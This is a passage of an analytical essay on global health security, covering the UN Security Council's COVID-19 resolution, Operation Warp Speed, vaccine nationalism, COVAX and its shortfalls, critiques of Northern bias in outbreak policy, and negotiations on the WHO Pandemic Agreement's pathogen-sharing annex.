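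The next dispute was over WHO. On 14 April President Trump halted American funding for the organization while his administration reviewed its handling of the pandemic, and six weeks later he said the United States would leave it. American diplomats therefore rejected any mention of WHO. China insisted on one, and the Council had named WHO in its resolutions on HIV/AIDS and Ebola. China also opposed American language about transparency, according to *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, a legal commentary. On 7 May France and Tunisia, which were drafting the text, proposed the phrase "specialized health agencies", but Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020) records that the United States rejected this too.

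In late June the drafters got around the problem by having the Council state that it had "considered" a General Assembly resolution of 2 April, which acknowledged WHO's crucial role. Both powers accepted this. Russia then objected to a change in the wording on sanctions. Guterres had suggested waiving sanctions that weakened a country's ability to fight the virus, and at American request the drafters had agreed to "recognize" his proposals instead of welcoming them. Russia did not pursue its objection, and all 15 members voted for Resolution 2532 on 1 July.

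In the resolution, the Council demanded an end to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, exempting operations against terrorist groups. It called the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. This was stronger than its wording on HIV/AIDS but weaker than that on Ebola, although COVID-19 had already killed more than 40 times as many people as the West African Ebola epidemic.

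The International Crisis Group, a research organization that works to prevent wars, noted that pandemics had often seemed one of the most promising new subjects for the Security Council. In 2014 the Council passed its Ebola resolution within three weeks of a request from the affected countries, and no permanent member had blamed another for the disease. In 2020 the American government treated COVID-19 partly as something China had done, a form of national securitization, which made it harder to agree on a text about a danger to everyone.

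The delay probably did little harm to the medical response, since the Council has no vaccines or hospitals. It may have weakened the ceasefire appeal, and by June some people were asking whether the Council's support still added anything. In February 2021, after the change of government in Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 2565. The resolution called for pauses in fighting so that people could be vaccinated, and it expressed support for cooperation through COVAX but did not require any country to give up doses.

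### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, on 15 May 2020. Its initial budget was $10 billion, according to the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable. Its goal was 300 million doses of vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was its chief adviser, and General Gustave Perna, head of the Army's supply command, was its chief operating officer. At the launch, Perna promised, "We will defeat the enemy", and Trump said the government would use "every plane, truck and soldier required", as Inside Defense's *DOD takes lead role in Trump's 'Operation Warp Speed' vaccine effort* reported.

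A vaccine usually takes years to develop, partly because companies wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains how the programme shortened this process. Companies combined or overlapped some phases of clinical trials, and they started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether a vaccine worked. If a trial failed, the doses would be useless, so the government took on much of the financial risk. It also spread its money across six vaccines based on three technologies. All the companies still collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

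The military mostly provided engineering, contracting and logistics. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials asked for 16 Defense Department staff to work in quality control at two plants. Officials also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to prioritize 18 supply contracts, so suppliers had to fill those orders before others. Commercial carriers delivered most of the vaccine, although Trump had promised that soldiers would deliver it.

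The first Americans outside clinical trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020. The two vaccines that regulators authorized that month were about 95 percent effective in trials. Production fell behind schedule, and companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January. The government's funding commitments still grew, from about $13 billion by the end of 2020 to at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). By 1 April it had bought 1.2 billion doses, enough for at least 600 million people in a country of about 330 million. The Biden administration dropped the name "Operation Warp Speed" on its first day but kept the partnership.

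Emergency framing explains only part of this success. Scientists had already worked for years on mRNA, the technology behind the first two vaccines. Pfizer sold doses to the programme but took no American government money for development, and its partner BioNTech received support from the German government. But the emergency gave officials a political reason to spend billions on doses that might have gone to waste, which they would struggle to justify in a normal budget. The programme aimed to supply Americans, and for the first few months of 2021 it did almost nothing for anyone else.

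### Why each government bought first

A government practises vaccine nationalism when it secures vaccines for its own population first, through advance purchases or export restrictions. Ordinary caution can lead to this behaviour, although the word "nationalism" suggests selfish leaders. In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. If each candidate had a 50 percent chance of success, a government that wanted to be more than 90 percent sure of getting a working vaccine would have had to order a full supply from four companies. On average two of the four would succeed, leaving the country with twice as much vaccine as it needed.

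Factories could not make enough vaccine for everyone in the first year, so each advance order also secured a place in the queue. Anthony So and Joshua Woo found in a 2020 *BMJ* study that high-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's population, had reserved 51 percent of the doses in orders that governments had announced by mid-November. A government that held back could not expect others to do the same, and would have got its vaccine later. The American government had already committed more than $12 billion to vaccine makers and still faced criticism for buying too little. TIME reported that the United States might not have ordered enough to get ahead of other rich countries.

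Export controls followed a similar logic:

- The United States did not formally ban vaccine exports, but its contracts and its priority rules meant that American factories mainly supplied Americans until the spring of 2021. The rules also affected ingredients and equipment. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, complained that American restrictions on raw materials were holding up his production.
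- The European Union began to require permits for vaccine exports at the end of January 2021, after the company AstraZeneca said it would deliver far fewer doses than planned. Exports to COVAX and to poorer countries were exempt. By late March the European Commission had approved 380 requests and refused one, a shipment of about 250,000 doses from Italy to Australia.
- India had sent more than 60 million doses abroad by the spring of 2021. In late March, as infections rose at home, it held back further exports. By early May the country was reporting more than 400,000 cases a day, and some hospitals had run out of oxygen.

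Voters in each place could reasonably ask why their government was letting vaccine leave while people at home were dying. India, a poor country in the middle of a catastrophe, had the strongest case for keeping its vaccine. But vaccine makers relied on suppliers in many countries, so an export restriction in one could slow production in another, and countries without factories had nothing to withhold in return. In *Planetary Precarity and 'More-Than-Human Security'*, Morrissey applies to the vaccine rollout Adam Ferhani and Simon Rushton's argument that governments talk about cooperation but put their own citizens first in a crisis.

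### How COVAX was meant to work

COVAX was meant to change these incentives by letting countries buy vaccines together. Its leaders were WHO, the vaccine fund Gavi, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, organized much of the delivery.

Countries took part in one of two groups. Richer "self-financing" countries paid for their own doses and could order enough for between 10 and 50 percent of their people. Donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. COVAX would use the money from both groups to reserve doses from many manufacturers. A small country that could afford only one contract by itself would have a share in a range of vaccines, and even a rich country would have a reserve in case the vaccines it had chosen failed. COVAX also hoped that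 the size of the pool would lower prices and give companies a reason to build more capacity.

COVAX planned to allocate doses to countries in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 percent of its people, roughly its health workers, the elderly and others at high risk. After that, it would give more weight to need. The philosopher and physician Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2020 that allocating by population ignored how badly each country was suffering, so a country that had almost eliminated the virus would get as many doses per person as one with overflowing hospitals. Their criticism was fair, but a simple rule was easier for nearly 200 governments to accept, and a country with few cases could face a surge within months.

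COVAX's target was two billion doses by the end of 2021. In September 2020, the Trump administration refused to join, partly because of WHO's role. The United States joined after President Biden took office in January 2021.

### Late money and India's export halt

The plan depended on rich countries buying much of their vaccine through the pool, but COVAX also let them sign their own contracts, and nearly every country that could do so did. COVAX therefore had to compete for doses with its own wealthiest members, which came to use it as a form of insurance. *A Beautiful Idea*, by the journalist Ann Danaiya Usher (*The Lancet*, June 2021), describes how a scheme founded on solidarity fell short as rich countries bought up the early supply for themselves.

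COVAX was also slower to sign contracts, because it had to raise money from donors first. By the end of 2020 it had pledges of about $2.4 billion for the 92 poorer economies, and the total reached $9.6 billion only in June 2021. The American government had ordered vaccine from Moderna in August 2020, but COVAX didn't sign with Moderna until May 2021 and expected only 34 million Moderna doses that year.

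COVAX's early supply depended on the Serum Institute, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. This was a sensible choice in 2020 because the company had enormous capacity, charged about $3 a dose, and made a vaccine that clinics could keep in an ordinary refrigerator. The first delivery, 600,000 doses, reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. A month later COVAX had received 28 million doses from the Serum Institute and was expecting up to 90 million more in March and April. India's export halt stopped nearly all of them, and UNICEF estimated that COVAX would be 190 million doses behind schedule by June. Indian deliveries did not resume until late November.

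Donations filled part of the gap. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, promised 870 million doses in June 2021, and donated doses became a large part of COVAX's supply. Many arrived at short notice and close to expiry, which made it hard for health ministries to plan. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because the vaccine was about to expire. Nigeria destroyed about a million expired doses that month.

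COVAX delivered more than 900 million doses by the end of 2021, less than half its target. It reached one billion in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, about two years after the target date, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies.

### What unequal vaccination cost

Two groups of researchers used mathematical models to estimate how many people died because vaccine was unequally distributed. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled poor countries receiving more vaccine while everyone else kept theirs. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, instead kept the world's supply fixed and modeled moving doses from rich countries to poor ones.

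Watson's group estimated how fast the virus had been spreading in each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, by fitting a model to deaths. Official figures miss many deaths in poor countries, so the group also used excess deaths, the number above the normal level, with estimates by *The Economist* where no data existed. They then ran the model again without vaccines. Using excess deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021, with a range of 19.1 to 20.4 million. Using official deaths, the estimate was 14.4 million. To estimate the effect of the missed targets, they modelled vaccination in each country that had fallen short as just fast enough to reach the target.

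Moore's group modelled 152 countries linked by the spread of new variants. In their most generous scenario, all countries pooled their vaccines from the start of 2021 and divided them according to how many people in each were still unvaccinated.

| Scenario | Supply | Additional deaths prevented by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Every poorer COVAX country fully vaccinates 20 percent of eligible people (Watson and colleagues) | Increased | 156,900 (147,800 to 165,400) |
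| Every country fully vaccinates 40 percent, WHO's target (Watson and colleagues) | Increased | 599,300 (577,700 to 622,400) |
| Full sharing, with no change in restrictions (Moore and colleagues) | Unchanged | 1.3 million |

Meeting COVAX's own target would have increased the number of deaths that vaccines prevented worldwide by less than 1 percent, but those additional lives saved would have been concentrated in a few places. In low-income countries, vaccinating 20 percent of people would have prevented 45 percent more deaths than vaccines actually did, and vaccinating 40 percent would have prevented more than twice as many. Fewer than 4 percent of people in those countries were fully vaccinated by December 2021, compared with 69 percent in high-income countries.

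The ranges in the table understate the real uncertainty. They account for uncertainty about how fast the virus spread and how well vaccines worked, but not about whether governments would have kept the same restrictions without vaccines, which Watson and colleagues had to assume. Estimates for low-income countries also depend heavily on using excess deaths instead of official deaths. Vaccines saved an estimated 180,000 lives in those countries based on excess deaths, but about 20,000 based on official deaths. WHO and Gavi, which ran COVAX, helped fund the study, but the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

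In Watson's results, much of the vaccines' effect in the first half of 2021 was in lower-middle-income countries, because of the huge wave of infections in India. The doses that India kept were therefore saving lives too, and a fair estimate of the harm from its export halt would have to subtract those lives.

According to Moore's results, full vaccine sharing with unchanged restrictions would have reduced deaths by 39 percent in low-income countries but increased them by 22 percent in high-income ones. If vaccine had gone to the oldest people in the world first, the changes would have been smaller, a 30 percent fall and a 16 percent rise, because rich countries have more old people. The results would have been much better if rich countries had also relaxed their restrictions more slowly, with global deaths over 2020 and 2021 falling from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people.

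That last figure deserves some caution. Moore and colleagues assumed that more transmissible variants appear once a certain share of the world has caught the virus, so in their model fewer infections delay or prevent the Delta variant. But variants arise by chance, so Delta could have emerged even with far fewer cases. They also assumed that every country could distribute the vaccine it received and that most people would accept it, which was not true everywhere.

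### Whether rich countries could have shared more

COVAX's defenders point out that nothing like it had worked before. In the influenza pandemic of 2009, rich countries also bought most of the vaccine, and WHO eventually delivered only 78 million donated doses to 77 countries. Effective drugs for AIDS had taken years to reach Africa. COVAX began with no money and no vaccine, and started deliveries within a year. When it closed, its partners reported that it had supplied about three-quarters of the COVID-19 vaccine that low-income countries received. They also reported that 57 percent of people in the 92 poorer economies had received a full initial course, compared with 67 percent worldwide. They estimated that COVAX had prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in those economies. But many of the doses came after large waves of infection, when people had already died or gained some immunity.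 Moore and colleagues found that, for this reason, late sharing saved far fewer lives than early sharing.

Other critics blamed the way COVAX was organized. In a 2021 article in *Global Public Health*, Katerini Storeng, Antoine de Bengy Puyvallée and Felix Stein called it a "super public-private partnership" that joined several existing partnerships among states, companies and foundations. They argued that the result was so complicated that it was hard to hold anyone responsible. In a later article, Puyvallée and Storeng argued that the turn to donations let rich governments use spare vaccine for diplomacy and good publicity, and made poorer countries depend on their generosity. This explains why the donated doses were so hard to plan for. It less convincingly explains the shortage of early 2021, because a simpler and more accountable COVAX would still have had to compete with richer buyers.

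The disagreement is about what rich governments would have accepted. Usher's criticism implies that they could have bought through the pool as promised. A defender of COVAX can reply that they would not have joined a scheme that stopped them from signing their own contracts, so the choice was between a weak pool and none. Supporters often argued that sharing was in everyone's interest, with the slogan "no one is safe until everyone is safe". *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made a version of this argument with a model that included travel between countries. But Moore's model suggests that in 2021 a rich country could make itself much safer by vaccinating its own people first. To share doses instead, its government would have had to ask voters to accept either more deaths or longer restrictions in return for benefits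 that were mostly abroad or in the future.

Moore's group also modelled a compromise in which each country kept its vaccine until it had offered two doses to everyone over 65, and then shared the rest. This preserved much more of the benefit of sharing than waiting until everyone over 40 had been offered two doses. Emanuel and other philosophers defended a similar compromise in 2021, arguing that a government may give its own residents priority until deaths fall to a level that people would not regard as a crisis, but must then let vaccine go where it will do more good. By this standard, the early purchases are much easier to defend than the later booster campaigns. In August 2021 WHO asked rich countries to delay booster shots so that others could have first doses. Several went ahead, although most of their older people were already fully vaccinated. They could cite the Delta variant and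 evidence that protection was fading.

Another option was to make more vaccine, which would have required less sacrifice from voters in rich countries. *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* (Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole, 2023) found that dividing the existing supply equally would not have stopped the pandemic. Vaccinating 60 percent more people would have stopped it in about a year even with the unequal distribution, and 32 percent more would have been enough with an equal one. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products so that more companies could make them. Drug companies and several rich countries replied that the real obstacles were shortages of skills, equipment and raw materials. WTO members agreed on a much narrower waiver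 in June 2022, when the world had more vaccine than it could use.

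## Whose security global health security protects

The unequal sharing of COVID-19 vaccine strengthened an older criticism of global health security. Critics say the field has a Northern bias, meaning it mainly serves rich countries, most of which are in the northern hemisphere. They argue that governments rank diseases more by the threat they pose to rich countries than by how many people they kill. In their view, rich countries then receive most of the protection, even though poor countries provide the early warning and much of the containment.

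### The charge of Northern bias

Davies (2008), in *Securitizing infectious disease*, argued that Western governments and WHO together presented infectious disease as a threat to survival. The arrangements they built put Western fears of outbreaks arriving from abroad above preventing those outbreaks. WHO had its own reason to cooperate, because disease surveillance gave it more authority.

Rushton (2011), in *Global Health Security*, asked whose security the policy protected, and from what. He found that Western officials and scholars largely agreed that the dangers were fast-spreading infections, HIV/AIDS and biological weapons. Of the world's ten leading causes of death, only HIV/AIDS was on that list. He also noted that, with a few exceptions, the 2005 International Health Regulations do not cover an epidemic that stays inside one country, however many people it kills.

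Rushton objected to the burden that containing outbreaks places on poor countries. They have to build surveillance systems that may not be their own priority, and in an emergency they may have to slaughter poultry or buy expensive drugs. He supported containment itself and thought people in the West had as much right to protection as anyone else, but he wanted governments to admit who benefits and who bears the burden so that they could debate the priorities openly.

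The list of leading causes of death is weaker evidence of a bias towards rich countries than it looks. Heart disease and stroke top the list, but rich countries don't treat them as security threats even though they kill millions of people there. The list shows that governments prefer to act against sudden, contagious dangers. To show a bias towards rich countries, one has to compare diseases or outbreaks that are otherwise similar.

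In a more recent critique, *Health security*, Akhavein, Sheel and Abimbola (2025) ask why officials speak of "health security" when "public health" might do. They add the people whom emergency measures affect as a third group, alongside the speaker and audience of securitization theory. In one of their examples, from a rich country, the authorities in Melbourne confined about 3,000 residents of public housing towers to their homes in July 2020, and some ran out of food and medicine. Many of the residents had non-European backgrounds. The burden of health security can therefore be unequal within a country as well as between countries.

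### Which diseases get attention and money

Zika is a fairly good comparison. The mosquito that spreads it also spreads dengue, chikungunya and yellow fever. *The oversecuritization of global health* (Wenham 2019) notes that these diseases arguably cause more illness and death than Zika but had never attracted attention on the same scale. WHO declared an emergency over Zika in 2016, a few months before the Olympic Games in Brazil, and the US government provided $1.1 billion. Besides fear for rich countries, Zika drew this response because it was new to the Americas and doctors suspected that it was causing severe brain damage in newborn babies.

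The history of mpox is stronger evidence, because it lets us compare responses to the same disease in different places. Doctors had known of human cases in central Africa since 1970. WHO first declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022, after it had spread through Europe and North America. Rich countries vaccinated many of the people at risk that year. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had most of the deaths, received its first doses in September 2024.

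Congo had also waited for an emergency declaration over Ebola. WHO's expert committee met four times before the organization declared one in July 2019, and by then nearly 1,700 people had died. The declaration came days after a case appeared in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. The timing was consistent with the rules, which define an emergency partly by the danger to other countries, but Rushton was criticizing that definition.

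Emergency spending follows a similar pattern. In December 2014, the US Congress approved nearly twice as much emergency money for Ebola as the world spent on controlling malaria in 2015, which was about $2.9 billion. Malaria killed more than 400,000 people that year, many times more than the entire West African Ebola epidemic. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Ebola might have killed far more people without a response. Still, malaria kills on this scale every year without prompting a similar vote.

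Routine aid, by contrast, put little money into preparing for pandemics. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated that this work received less than 1 percent of international health aid in 2019, much less than HIV/AIDS, malaria, or the health of mothers and children. Donors did neglect some major causes of death, such as heart disease and cancer, but not in order to pay for outbreak surveillance.

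The main programme for outbreak surveillance was the Global Health Security Agenda, which the United States launched in February 2014 with WHO and more than two dozen other countries. It aimed to help countries build the capacities that the 2005 rules required but did not fund. It covered eleven areas, including laboratories, disease reporting, trained staff, emergency operations centres, vaccination and the control of drug-resistant infections. The United States promised $1 billion, mostly from the Ebola appropriation, to help an initial 17 countries.

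Calain and Abu Sa'Da classed the Agenda as an American-led political and technical alliance. But its ten-country steering group included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Chile. Its membership was much broader than that of the similarly named Global Health Security Initiative, which seven rich countries, Mexico and the European Commission had formed after the attacks of September 2001. The Agenda's eleven areas of work partly support the charge of bias. They included measles vaccination and better laboratories, which help local people whether or not an outbreak ever reaches Europe, but left out clean water and basic clinics, which would prevent many more deaths in poor countries. Wenham also points out that several countries, including Bangladesh and Sierra Leone, gave their armed forces a formal role in the work.

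### What poor countries gain

Defenders of global health security reply that early warning protects poor countries first, because an outbreak usually does the most harm where it starts and in neighbouring countries. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, a city of more than 10 million people. Nigerian officials traced nearly 900 contacts using staff and an emergency centre from the campaign against polio, which foreign donors had helped to fund. The outbreak ended after 20 cases and eight deaths.

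Governments have also funded programmes out of self-interest that they might not have funded out of altruism. Security arguments helped to bring AIDS to the attention of American presidents, although PEPFAR's planners gave other reasons for the programme. Latin American governments took up mosquito control because of Zika, and Wenham credits them with reducing dengue and yellow fever as well. Rushton accepted that measures against outbreaks might bring long-term benefits to poor countries. He also quoted Davies's later observation that global health had made little progress without appeals to the interests of states and the rich world.

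However, these benefits are often side effects, and they may last only as long as the donor feels threatened. Killing mosquitoes lowers infections for a season or two. Piped water and waste collection would remove the places where mosquitoes breed, but they take years to provide. An emergency can also draw staff and money away from ordinary care. Alyssa Parpia and colleagues estimated in 2016 that if the Ebola epidemic halved access to treatment in West Africa, it caused about 10,600 more deaths from malaria, HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis. That is almost as many as Ebola killed. However, much of the disruption came from the virus and people's fear of clinics, and would have happened even if nobody had treated Ebola as a security threat.

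Security agencies create a further risk when they use health programmes for their own purposes. In 2011 the CIA hired a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann later found that child vaccination fell more in districts where Islamist parties had stronger support. The CIA said in 2014 that it had stopped using vaccination programmes in its operations, but by then gunmen in Pakistan had killed dozens of polio workers and their guards.

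Some advocates have tried to share in the benefits by describing mental illness, salty food or universal health care as security issues. Wenham calls this oversecuritization. She fears that audiences will tire of the claim and fail to respond to the next major epidemic, so she would reserve the term "global health emergency" for the largest events and use milder terms for the rest. She admits that the problems described in milder terms might then get less attention. Akhavein and colleagues worry that supporters of universal health care who justify it as a defence against epidemics may find it harder to argue for it on the grounds of health alone.

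### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019, two months before COVID-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It gave 195 countries a score out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2. At a press conference in February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking as evidence that his country was ready.

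By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths, more than any other country, and Britain had one of the highest death rates in Europe. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index scores of OECD members, most of them rich, with their cases, deaths, recoveries and tests. It concluded that the index had overestimated the preparedness of some high scorers and underestimated that of some lower scorers. Goldschmidt (2022) reports in *The Global Health Security Index* that other early studies found higher death rates in countries rated as better prepared.

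Most of the early comparisons relied on official death counts, which are less complete in poor countries, and did not fully adjust for the older populations of rich ones. Later analyses used excess deaths and adjusted for age, which mostly reversed the result. Among non-island countries, the correlation between the 2019 score and excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was −0.53, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality. This leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. New Zealand, an island country that could close its borders effectively, had ranked only 35th.

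In their defence, the index's publishers fairly point out on the GHS Index website that the 2019 edition found no country adequately prepared. But Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer report in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that some observers still saw a need to rethink how preparedness is measured. The later results suggest that laboratories and trained staff save lives, which supports helping poor countries get them. However, the scores could not show whether a government would use the capacity it had, and ranking first could lead a rich country to believe that the danger lay elsewhere.

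### Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples

From 1952, national laboratories sent influenza viruses to a WHO network free of charge. Its scientists used them to track how influenza was changing and to prepare strains for vaccines, which companies then made and sold. In the mid-2000s the scientists were especially interested in H5N1, a bird influenza that had killed most of the people known to have caught it. Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country.

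Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO's laboratories. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. WHO had promised in its 2005 guidance that its laboratories would ask before passing viruses to outsiders, but Indonesia had not given permission. Supari mainly objected that Indonesia was giving away the raw material for a vaccine it would be unable to buy, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's limited production capacity. She also suggested that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons, though there was no evidence of this.

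Her critics argued that the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people. One of them was Richard Holbrooke, who had brought HIV/AIDS to the Security Council. In a 2008 newspaper article with the journalist Laurie Garrett, he attacked the idea that a country could own a virus. The law did not clearly settle the matter, because the 2005 health regulations require governments to share information about outbreaks but do not explicitly require them to hand over samples.

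Stefan Elbe, who had weighed the ethics of treating AIDS as a security threat, argued in 2010 that the security framing had contributed to the dispute. Fear of a pandemic led rich governments to buy up vaccines and drugs, and made Indonesia's samples valuable enough to bargain with. Other developing countries shared some of Indonesia's distrust. At talks on virus sharing in November 2007, the European Union proposed a statement that mentioned "global health security". Rushton records that Indonesia, India, Brazil and Thailand objected, and the negotiators dropped the term.

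In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which met much of Indonesia's demand. Countries agreed to quickly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. A vaccine company that wants viruses from the network must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 percent for poor countries at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs, a share that came to $28 million a year.

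There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so nobody knows whether the contracts would hold. A government could still stop a company from exporting the vaccine it had promised. The framework also covers only influenza, so it was of no help when the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus.

### Travel bans after the Omicron report

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new COVID-19 variant, later named Omicron, that scientists there and in Botswana had found. The 2005 rules were meant to produce this kind of early warning. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The American restrictions covered eight countries, most of which had not reported a case. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

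Governments could reply that they did not yet know how dangerous the variant was, and that even a short delay would let more people get booster shots. This argument would have been more convincing if they had treated all affected countries alike. Belgium reported a case on 26 November, and Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, but the United States did not extend its travel restrictions to either country. It lifted the restrictions on 31 December, when Omicron was already causing most American cases.

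Akhavein and colleagues see a colonial attitude in the travel bans. That motive is hard to prove, but the unequal treatment is clear. The bans hurt tourism at the start of the southern summer, and the loss of flights threatened supplies of the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to study the variant. South African scientists still reported further variants in 2022, but a government with less independent scientists might have decided to withhold such findings.

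### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which extends the bargain over influenza to other pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, according to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it donated and the rest at affordable prices.

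Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. A fifth of that would have been more than twice what COVAX delivered that year, and much of it would have arrived earlier. This assumes that every large manufacturer took part and that no government blocked exports. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that often argues for developing countries' interests, complained that the rest of the agreement relies heavily on voluntary commitments, including for sharing the technology to make vaccines.

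The agreement cannot yet take effect because the Assembly left the central bargain, on pathogen access and benefit sharing, to an annex that it has not adopted. Countries can sign the agreement only after the annex is adopted, and 60 must then ratify it, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, and in May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year.

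*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the countries that supplied samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would accept binding obligations early on. The European Union's "hybrid" model would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several kinds of access. Both include binding contracts and a way to trace each sample to its origin.

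Developing and industrialized countries disagree most about when a user of pathogens should have to promise something in return. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would attach obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that strict terms for early research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage people to get pathogens elsewhere. Developing countries have good reason to want the obligations in writing, because in 2021 they had promises without contracts and received vaccines late.

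The EU's warning about other sources also has some merit. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding access gives poor countries little leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen or its sequence from someone else. He proposes that governments impose the obligations when they authorize or buy a product, without having to prove which sample the company used. This would be easier to enforce, but vaccine makers' most important markets are mainly in rich countries, whose governments would have to agree to enforce it. Pakistan, speaking for its region, gave another reason to link access to benefits, saying that countries will share quickly when they can see what they get in return.

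When the ninth round of talks opened on 2 November 2026, Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The round ended on 13 November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair described considerable progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March, with the aim of finishing before the Assembly meets in May 2027. Until enough countries ratify the agreement, a country that discovers a dangerous new virus other than influenza has no guarantee of receiving vaccine in return for sharing it.

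## When security framing brought money and cooperation, and when it did not

Governments have talked about global health security for more than two decades and spent billions of dollars in its name, but they have not agreed on binding rules for sharing vaccines. Across this and other issues, a security framing usually came with attention, sometimes with national spending, and rarely with binding commitments between governments.

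| Case | Attention | Money | Cooperation | Who acted, and for whom | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage (US policy, 1990s) | High among officials, low among the public | Billions for military clean-up, mostly for other reasons; aid abroad fell | No agreement traceable to the framing | Pentagon and diplomats, mainly for American bases and interests | Faded by 2001 |
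| Climate change at the Security Council (from 2007) | Repeated debates | About $4 million a year for the UN's climate security mechanism | One general statement in 2011; a veto in 2021 | UN missions and advisers, for people in conflict zones | Continues, without American support since 2025 |
| Climate change in US defence planning | High among officers and analysts | Base protection and some research | Little | Armed forces, mainly for their own bases | About fifteen years, to 2025 |
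| HIV/AIDS (from 2000) | Highest in Washington | $13.7 billion worldwide in 2008 | Voluntary, including the Global Fund | Mostly civilian programmes, for patients in poor countries | Council interest lapsed by 2007; treatment money continued |
| SARS (2003) | Worldwide within weeks | Mostly spent at home | Binding rules in 2005, without penalties | WHO and health ministries, for all countries | Outbreak over in months; the rules remain |
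| Ebola (2014) | Late, then intense | $5.4 billion from the US Congress alone | Unanimous resolution that many states ignored | Civilians and soldiers, for West Africans and donors' own people | About two years |
| COVID-19 (from 2020) | Universal | At least $20 billion for the American vaccine programme | COVAX, voluntary and late; revised health rules in 2024 | National governments, for their own residents first | COVAX closed in 2023; talks on sharing continue |

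### Attention, spending and binding cooperation

Attention is the easiest of the three to get. Climate change had attention long before the Security Council first debated it. *Second Only to Nuclear War* (Allan 2017) dates its rise up the international agenda to between 1979 and 1988, when scientists began to depict it as a threat nearly as grave as nuclear war. Governments signed the UN climate treaty in 1992 as an ordinary environmental agreement. According to *Securitisation and the Environment*, rival security claims about climate change put it firmly on the political agenda but brought no emergency measures that everyone accepted.

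A government can approve its own spending without consent from abroad, as Congress did for Ebola. Binding cooperation is harder because many governments must accept limits on what they do, and a sense of danger can make them more suspicious of one another. *The Securitization of Global Environmental Policy* (2022) compares the 1992 Rio conference with international efforts on climate, ozone and forests. It finds that securitization raised the stakes but also provoked conflict, for example among the states negotiating a forest convention. India's 2021 objection at the Security Council, which was mainly about who would decide, fits this finding.

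### What wider studies find about money

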